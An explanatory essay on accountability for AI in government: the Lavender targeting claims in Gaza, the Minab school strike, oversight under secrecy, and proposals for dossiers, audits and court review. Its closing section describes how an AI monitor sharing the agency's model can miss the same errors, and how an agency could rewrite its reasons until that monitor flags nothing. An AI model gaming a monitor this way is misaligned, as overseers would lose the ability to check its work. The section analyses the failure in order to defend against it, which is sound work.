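American judges usually treat the choice of a military target abroad as a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 1998 the US government used cruise missiles to destroy a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case without deciding whether the factory had been a legitimate target.

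Congress has also barred most claims for damages arising from combat in wartime, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Lawsuits over strikes therefore rarely reach discovery, the stage that exposed the use of ChatGPT in the humanities grants case.

Israel's Supreme Court has been more willing to intervene. In 2006 it ruled that the legality of a targeted killing depends on the facts of each case, and it required an independent investigation of certain strikes, though only after the killing.

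### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024), which summarises their claims, could not verify them.

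The officers described very little human review. One, quoted by Longreads (2024) from the original article, said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. This check could expose a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman, so it would not have helped a man whose phone records happened to resemble a militant's.

One analyst could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need more than nine years at half an hour each. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. If that means one listed name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, but outsiders cannot check how the army measured accuracy.

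The army denied much of this in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. According to the statement, analysts had to verify each target independently, and commanders assessed proportionality for each strike. The army also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

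That last denial is hard to reconcile with evidence from Human Rights Watch (2024). In a presentation in February 2023, a senior officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool started with people the army already suspected and searched the wider population for others with similar data. The unit's commander suggested in a book that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise suspicion, although people fleeing a war often do both. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when and where the army used it.

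The war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army described how its tools and procedures were meant to work, while the officers described what happened after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

Elliott also doubts that the army's lawyers could keep up. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. That is short for such a decision, but much longer than 20 seconds, and the army had probably approved some of the targets before the war.

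A former US military lawyer who replied to Elliott objected that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, and that such review may be impossible in large-scale combat. But he had reviewed thousands of targets himself, and said he had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians by raising concerns. His experience is good evidence that legal review works when lawyers have time for it, and so a reason to worry when they do not.

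*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the army had accidentally exposed in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data, which included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, concerned a tool for monitoring evacuation, not Lavender.

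### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the death toll above 175.

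The building had once been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was a lawful target. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. A US official told the AP that one American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed targets did not know. Another person told the *Post* that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target.

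Michigan Public (2026) reported that the US military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

In September, experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They concluded that the missile had hit the building it was aimed at, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an AP report in Gulf News. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes their view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. A finding of recklessness is different from a finding that the US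 knew it was attacking a school. The report is not legally binding, and the White House rejected it.

### What is known about AI's part

No published official finding shows that AI caused the strike on the school. Cooper has confirmed that the US used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, and five people told the *Post* that the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven. Neither statement shows how the school became a target.

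The most direct reported link between AI and the strike is second-hand, from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. The recommendation could still have rested on an old human error. A former senior defence official warned the *Post* against assuming AI was to blame, because he would have been surprised if the site was not already on a target list. The US had prepared such lists for decades.

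The distinction affects what needs fixing. If Maven passed on an outdated entry, the main fault lay in the database, and AI made it worse chiefly by sending entries to commanders faster than staff could recheck them. If Maven misinterpreted current data and itself proposed the building, the same fault may have affected other targets. The system's logs and the history of the database entry would probably show which happened, but the military has published neither.

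Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. Amnesty wants the Pentagon's investigation to cover AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have had no reason to doubt the file.

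### What Congress and the press learned

By 12 March, people were publicly demanding that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, say whether the military had relied on AI in the attack (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). When the *Post* asked about AI, Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation.

Congress got little more information. Cooper testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base. On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Yet the AP had found earlier that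 month that much of the investigative work was complete and that Central Command was reviewing the results. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation's findings were still unpublished in late October.

The Democrats were in the minority and could not force the Pentagon to answer. But Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also told the AP that Congress had not received enough information. He sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which can hear secret evidence in closed session, so the need to keep information from the public does not explain why Congress received too little.

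Journalists obtained the main preliminary finding within a week. On 5 March Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Two officials confirmed the finding in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), and the *New York Times* reported that outdated data may have been the cause.

Outside experts also worked out who had fired. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) recounts how the investigative group Bellingcat used video and satellite images to identify a US Tomahawk missile. This contradicted Trump's suggestion that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk, since Iran is not known to have any. Images can show that a building was recognisably a school, but not whether an analyst, an old database or an AI system put it on the target list.

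### The checks that remain under secrecy

| Check | Access to secret material | Power over strikes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyer | The target file | Can advise against a strike beforehand | Relies on the same intelligence as the commander |
| Closed committee hearing | What the military supplies or the committee compels | Can change laws and budgets | Members cannot freely publish what they learn |
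| Inspector general | Internal records and staff | Can recommend changes | The defence secretary can block some inquiries |
| Leak to the press | Whatever the source has seen | None | The account is partial and usually anonymous |
| Analysis of images | None | None | Shows what was hit and not why |

Inspectors general are official watchdogs inside government departments. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general's access to classified evidence can still be valuable. In August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, and the Pentagon acknowledged responsibility within a month. The Air Force's inspector general later examined classified evidence and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no breach of the law.

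The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a military office Congress created in 2022, might also have helped before the Minab strike. Its work included updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. According to Wes Bryant, who worked there, Hegseth's drastic cuts to the office stopped the updates. Bryant also said it was already well known that the lists were out of date, so the cuts cannot be the whole explanation. But checking targets against a current list could catch a wrong one whether an analyst or an AI system had proposed it.

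### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have good reasons to keep targeting methods secret. An enemy who knew which phone habits raised a person's score could avoid them or imitate civilians, and published intelligence could expose an informant. Commanders also cannot wait for a court hearing while a crew prepares to launch a missile. Cooper said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. That speed may save lives if it helps forces destroy a launcher before it fires. The lawyer who replied to Elliott says better technology can also reduce harm to civilians by improving the choice of targets.

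These arguments are weaker for a building that has stood for years. Analysts had time before the war to compare the Minab site with satellite images, and anyone with an internet connection could see the play area. The need for secrecy also tends to fall after a strike. The senators asked only for an unclassified account, which could leave out sources and methods. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the rest, including any AI recommendation, without publishing it.

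Judges can sometimes test the government's claims about national security. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Trump administration responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, a federal judge permanently barred the government from enforcing its measures against Anthropic on 27 August 2026, ruling that they punished the company for protected speech. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security.

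The American company in the case was challenging a penalty against itself, not a targeting decision, so the judge could question the government's security rationale without second-guessing a military operation. A bereaved family from Minab that sued in the United States would face the same obstacles as the owners of the Sudanese factory.

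## Proposals to redesign the checks

Many of the failures in these cases seem to call for fuller records, better reasons and easier access to courts, but these requirements take time and money and can slow government down without making it easier to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change this one number. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

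Some of this work was surely worthwhile, because the limit affects millions of people's lungs and many companies' costs. But few of those people could have understood the preamble, and the old limit stayed in force while the agency wrote it.

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts and technology to deal with complicated problems, but the experts' work is then too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to judge. When judges cannot tell whether a pollution model is right, they instead check whether the agency kept a record, answered objections and gave reasons. Agencies respond by writing documents designed to survive lawsuits. Requirements accumulate until the procedure is as hard to follow as the science. Companies with their own lawyers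 and experts cope best, because they can comment on every draft and credibly threaten to sue.

Caputo thinks the US Supreme Court has recognized the problem but responded to it in the wrong way. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In June 2026 it ruled that Congress generally cannot protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. These decisions make it clearer who is responsible, but the need for someone who understands the pollution model remains.

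He proposes instead to make checking cheaper through three legal changes for agencies that use AI: a standard file on each system, a new process when a system changes significantly, and more deference from courts to agencies that audit their tools. He says the plan could fail if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models, because the file would then be just another layer of procedure.

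### A dossier on each system

Under one proposal, an agency would prepare a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopted a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the dossier. A tool that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts incoming mail.

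Suppose an agency uses a model to recommend decisions on 100,000 disability benefit claims a year, and an official decides each one. Caputo's nine headings might produce a dossier like this:

| Heading | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Role in decisions | The model recommends approval or refusal; officials overrule it in 6% of cases |
| Data | Claims from 2019 to 2024, with few from people under 25 |
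| Performance | Error rates overall and for each main group of claimants |
| Stress tests | The model often recommends refusal when a medical report is missing |
| Monitoring | Monthly checks, and the results that would trigger a review |
| Explanations | The model cites the evidence it used, but some citations are wrong |
| Change log | The date of each new version and the reason for it |
| Responsibility | The official who can approve changes or switch the model off |
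| Contract | What the supplier keeps secret, and what the agency may inspect |

The agency would pay for this, and suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover their own costs. Caputo expects the burden to be manageable because one evaluation can serve many decisions. If the dossier cost $200,000, it would add $2 to each of the 100,000 claims in the example. For a system that assessed 50 grants, it would add $4,000 to each.

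A dossier could reveal weak data, groups on which the system was not tested, and faults the agency knew about but ignored. It is much less likely to reveal improvised use of a chatbot. Neither the ChatGPT prompts in the US grants case nor the Copilot search in Birmingham began with an agency formally adopting a system, so nobody would have thought to prepare a dossier.

Parts of the idea are already in use. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, including 445 "high-impact" ones. White House guidance requires minimum safeguards for the high-impact uses. Caputo would also let courts enforce the documentation.

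### A benefits model that changes in July

Even an excellent dossier becomes outdated if the agency replaces the model it describes. Caputo would therefore require a new process after a "material" change to the model. He lists four signs of such a change: the model produces different results, relies on different factors, treats some groups differently or has a fundamentally different design.

If the supplier of the benefits model delivered a new version in July, the agency would run both versions on the same 2,000 past claims before switching.

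| Test claims | Old version recommends approval | New version recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 for physical conditions | 960 (60%) | 1,008 (63%) |
| 400 for mental health conditions | 240 (60%) | 184 (46%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 1,192 (59.6%) |

The new version recommends approval far less often for people with mental health conditions, but the overall approval rate has barely moved, so an agency that checked only the overall rate would miss this. If people with these conditions make up a fifth of the 50,000 who claim between July and December, the new version will recommend about 1,400 more refusals in that group than the old version would have.

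The agency investigates and finds that the new version gives less weight to letters from family doctors and more to hospital records, which many people with depression do not have. Claimants need to know this so they can send different evidence. Caputo would require the agency to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects.

This would be quicker than the public consultation that US agencies normally hold before they change a rule. However, Caputo also says that if a new model materially alters the standard an agency applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the full process for amending rules. The boundary is unclear because the agency could describe the July version as a better reading of the medical evidence, while a claimant could call it a new rule about which evidence counts. They might well go to court over which process the agency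 should have followed.

An agency could also reduce the test to a formality by setting a high threshold for material changes or by splitting one large change into several small ones. Comparing each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version in the original dossier would make the second tactic harder.

### Deference to agencies that audit

Caputo calls his third change "deference to audit". If an agency had completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but a general claim that AI is untrustworthy would fail. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that had skipped the audit.

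In September, for example, the agency might refuse a claimant with depression. According to the change log, it used the July version to assess her claim. If the agency never compared that version's results for different groups with those of the previous version, she has a strong case. If it did, and has good evidence that the previous version approved too many weak claims, she must show what is wrong with that evidence.

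If Caputo wins, she would not want the court to cancel every decision the model informed. Assuming officials followed the model's recommendations, the agency refused about 5,400 people with mental health conditions between July and December. The court could order the agency to reconsider those claims and leave the other 44,600 decisions in place.

Caputo suggests that units inside each agency conduct the audits, backed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. A central body would examine the systems with the highest stakes. Taxpayers would have to fund more technical staff for most of these bodies.

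If courts defer to audits, a favourable one can protect a bad system, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report protected Robodebt. Courts should therefore give more weight to test results that a challenger's expert can reproduce than to an auditor's approval.

The dossier could also encourage the kind of litigation Caputo wants to reduce. A well-funded company could challenge what the agency wrote under any of the nine headings, and a judge would have to decide whether the agency had complied before deferring to it. Caputo reports no pilot of the scheme, so his prediction about costs is still untested.

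### The view that existing checks are too weak

British scholars tend to worry instead that the checks are too weak. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, describe how a government system can go from design to daily use without effective scrutiny. No outside institution controls the design, parliament does not examine the system, and a court may defer to the government without looking at the code or data. Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, identifies three obstacles for the bodies that review automated decisions: too little transparency, gaps in regulation and a lack of expertise.

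Procedure can be both excessive and out of reach, because the two complaints concern different people. A chemical company can use it to delay a US regulation for years, while a disabled person who loses a benefit may never learn that a model assessed the claim. Reforms that help people who cannot afford experts are therefore worth more than reforms that give companies more documents to sue over.

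### What judges could change without new laws

Sales thinks British courts can adapt their existing methods to AI, but he acknowledges difficulties. Claimants may need to see code that a supplier keeps secret, and a judge could allow this under strict confidentiality. Each side may need experts, and the judge may have to hear them questioned in person. This would be slow and expensive, and claimants would take a financial risk because the losing side in England normally pays most of the winner's costs.

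He suggests three changes that would cost less. The duty of candour could apply before a claim begins, since a claimant needs to know how a system works to persuade a judge that there is a case to hear. Courts could group similar claims or choose a pilot case, because they have no formal process for examining many decisions made with the same algorithm. They could also extend the three-month time limit more readily. If a British ministry ran the imagined benefits model, a charity might not notice the pattern until November, when people refused benefits in July would already have missed the deadline.

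Sales is more cautious about asking judges to decide whether a whole system is unfair. The Supreme Court warned in 2021 that this could draw courts into statistical exercises for which they are poorly equipped. Since 2020, he has discussed letting courts refer such questions to an expert "algorithm commission". It would need public funding, but it could catch faults that no single case reveals. The commission was still a proposal in 2025. One risk is that judges might simply adopt its conclusions, much as officials adopt a model's.

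Courts also have to decide what to do about a system that has made thousands of unlawful decisions. Sales would have them give the government time to repair an expensive and generally effective tool rather than force the government to scrap it. This is sensible for future decisions but does nothing for people who have already lost money, so a court that allows such a delay should also require the authority to find and recheck their cases.

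He also suggests that courts could be somewhat more willing to accept explanations given after a decision, since an automated system may be unable to give reasons on the spot, though he thinks courts should examine these explanations carefully. This is riskier than his other suggestions because language models produce plausible reasons so easily. A late explanation should count for little unless records from the time of the decision support it.

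In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), a lecture in Singapore, Sales argues that a single judgment can also improve later decisions, because government lawyers apply its principles to new systems. His best example is a 2020 case about South Wales Police, who used facial recognition to compare people on camera with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held that the force had broken equality law because it had not checked whether the software had an unacceptable racial bias. The force had to check this "either directly or by way of independent verification", and the claimant did not have to prove bias.

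### Assessments before use and audits for the court

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would require the government to assess every automated system before buying or using it. The assessment would cover equality and human rights as well as data protection, and the government could not use a system that failed. Departments and suppliers would pay, though they might save money by finding a fault before launch. Such an assessment could have caught the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare model. It could easily have missed the faults that appeared only in Amsterdam's live pilot. This is one reason to repeat assessments after launch, as the two scholars recommend.

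Proponents recognise that impact assessments could turn into box-ticking. British guidance already recommends them for AI that public bodies buy, but in the Singapore lecture Sales reports the criticism that nothing makes public bodies follow the guidance, especially when they are under pressure to save money. Even a legal duty may not be enough. British data protection law requires organisations to consult the regulator before certain high-risk uses of personal data, and the government admitted in 2022 that compliance was low.

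The power to block a system would give the assessment more force than Canada's, which a department completes and publishes itself. But the assessment's effectiveness would depend largely on who holds that power. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards mention a new AI commission, a parliamentary committee and an existing forum of regulators, without choosing among them. A parliamentary committee would be independent of the department but would struggle to test hundreds of systems.

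For systems already in use, the two scholars propose that courts combine audits with the duty of candour. The authority would disclose an audit of how the system works in practice, and an expert would help the judge interpret it. In the benefits example, the audit could show the fall in approvals even if no official had mentioned it in a witness statement. The authority would bear most of the cost, although the claimant might need an expert too.

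An audit of the January version could be useless if the July version assessed the claim, so the court should ask for the version and the dates. The government might also resist disclosure on national security grounds, or because people could use the information to cheat. Audits of algorithms were still uncommon in 2025.

The Post Office litigation suggests that technical evidence can help a court identify faults in software. The Post Office had prosecuted branch managers over money that its Horizon accounting software recorded as missing. In 2019, after hearing from technical experts, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could have created such shortfalls. Few benefit claimants could bring a similar case, because this was an ordinary civil claim with extensive disclosure and the managers needed outside funding.

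### Who has to prove that the system works

English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer works properly unless someone gives reason to doubt it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards consider this a poor starting point for reviewing government software, because the authority has the data, the code and the test results, while the person affected usually has only a letter. Robodebt showed how much the burden of proof matters, because the government made recipients disprove debts it had not been able to establish.

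Sales favours a limited change that would require the authority, when there are signs of a systemic problem, to explain how its system works and what results it produces. He points out that courts already expect explanations from whichever side holds the information, and may draw unfavourable conclusions if that side fails to call an obvious witness. In the benefits example, a charity might show that claims with similar medical evidence succeeded in spring and failed in autumn. The ministry would then have to produce its comparison of the two versions or admit that it had none.

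Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, proposes a broader reversal for Poland. He argues that individuals practically cannot prove an error without access to the system's logic, so authorities would have to meet a minimum standard of "algorithmic justification". Many might fail it at first, since Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported in 2023 that the government bodies it examined lacked full technical documentation and ways to verify that their algorithms worked correctly.

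Under the broader version, an authority with an accurate system but poor records could lose cases to people who were not entitled to a benefit, and it would have to prepare a technical defence even against hopeless claims. The limited version mostly avoids these problems. The best argument for accepting some of this burden is that the authority can avoid it by keeping better records, whereas a claimant cannot produce evidence that the authority holds.

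Either version could become a formality if judges accepted a standard statement that the supplier had tested the software. A useful explanation would have to cover the people affected and the version of the software that assessed them. In the facial recognition case, the court required part of this by making the police investigate bias. In both lectures, though, Sales treats the rules for AI as something courts have only begun to work out.

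### AI for courts and legislators

Overseers could also use AI themselves. Caputo imagines a tool that lets congressional staff ask questions about the full record behind a regulation, such as which alternatives the agency rejected. The tool could also show how much a conclusion depends on a contestable assumption. For example, a safety rule that costs $900 million and is expected to save 100 lives seems worthwhile if the agency values each life at $10 million, for a total benefit of $1 billion, but not if it values each life at $8 million, for a total of $800 million. The choice between those values is partly political, and legislators could debate it without mastering the rest of the analysis.

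AI could test the reasons for individual decisions too. If an agency says it refused a claim because a medical report was out of date, an auditor could change only the date and run the claim through the model again. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason was probably not the decisive one. Caputo adds that AI auditors could examine every decision instead of a sample, and could look for officials who approve recommendations too quickly to have read the files.

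Congress's existing research and audit bodies could build such tools at a cost Caputo considers modest, but he reports no trial of them in a court or legislature. His earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), warns that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests. He recommends giving AI limited tasks, requiring reasons and public input, and leaving important decisions to an accountable human. These safeguards have the same weakness as human review inside an agency, since a busy legislator can approve an AI summary without opening the record.

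Also, a search tool can search only the documents it receives, so it could not have found evidence of ChatGPT's use in the incomplete record that the US government first gave the court in the humanities case.

An overseer that relies on the same model as the agency may also repeat the agency's mistakes. If a model summarises 10,000 case files and leaves out an important fact in 500 of them, a different model that catches 80% of the omissions would leave 100 undetected. If the overseer instead uses the original model, and it misses the same facts in 90% of the 500 files, 450 omissions would remain. The two summaries would agree in nearly all of these cases, and the overseer could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

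This could happen without anyone intending it, since a few companies supply most of the leading models. In Britain, the Consult tool and both Home Office asylum tools used OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agency that knew a court used the same model could also rewrite its reasons until the model flagged no faults in them.

Overseers can reduce the risk by choosing a model from another developer, giving it the original files instead of the agency's summaries, and planting known errors to see how many it finds. Different models may still miss the same errors if they were trained on similar data. People therefore need to read a random sample of complete files before they see any model's analysis of them.
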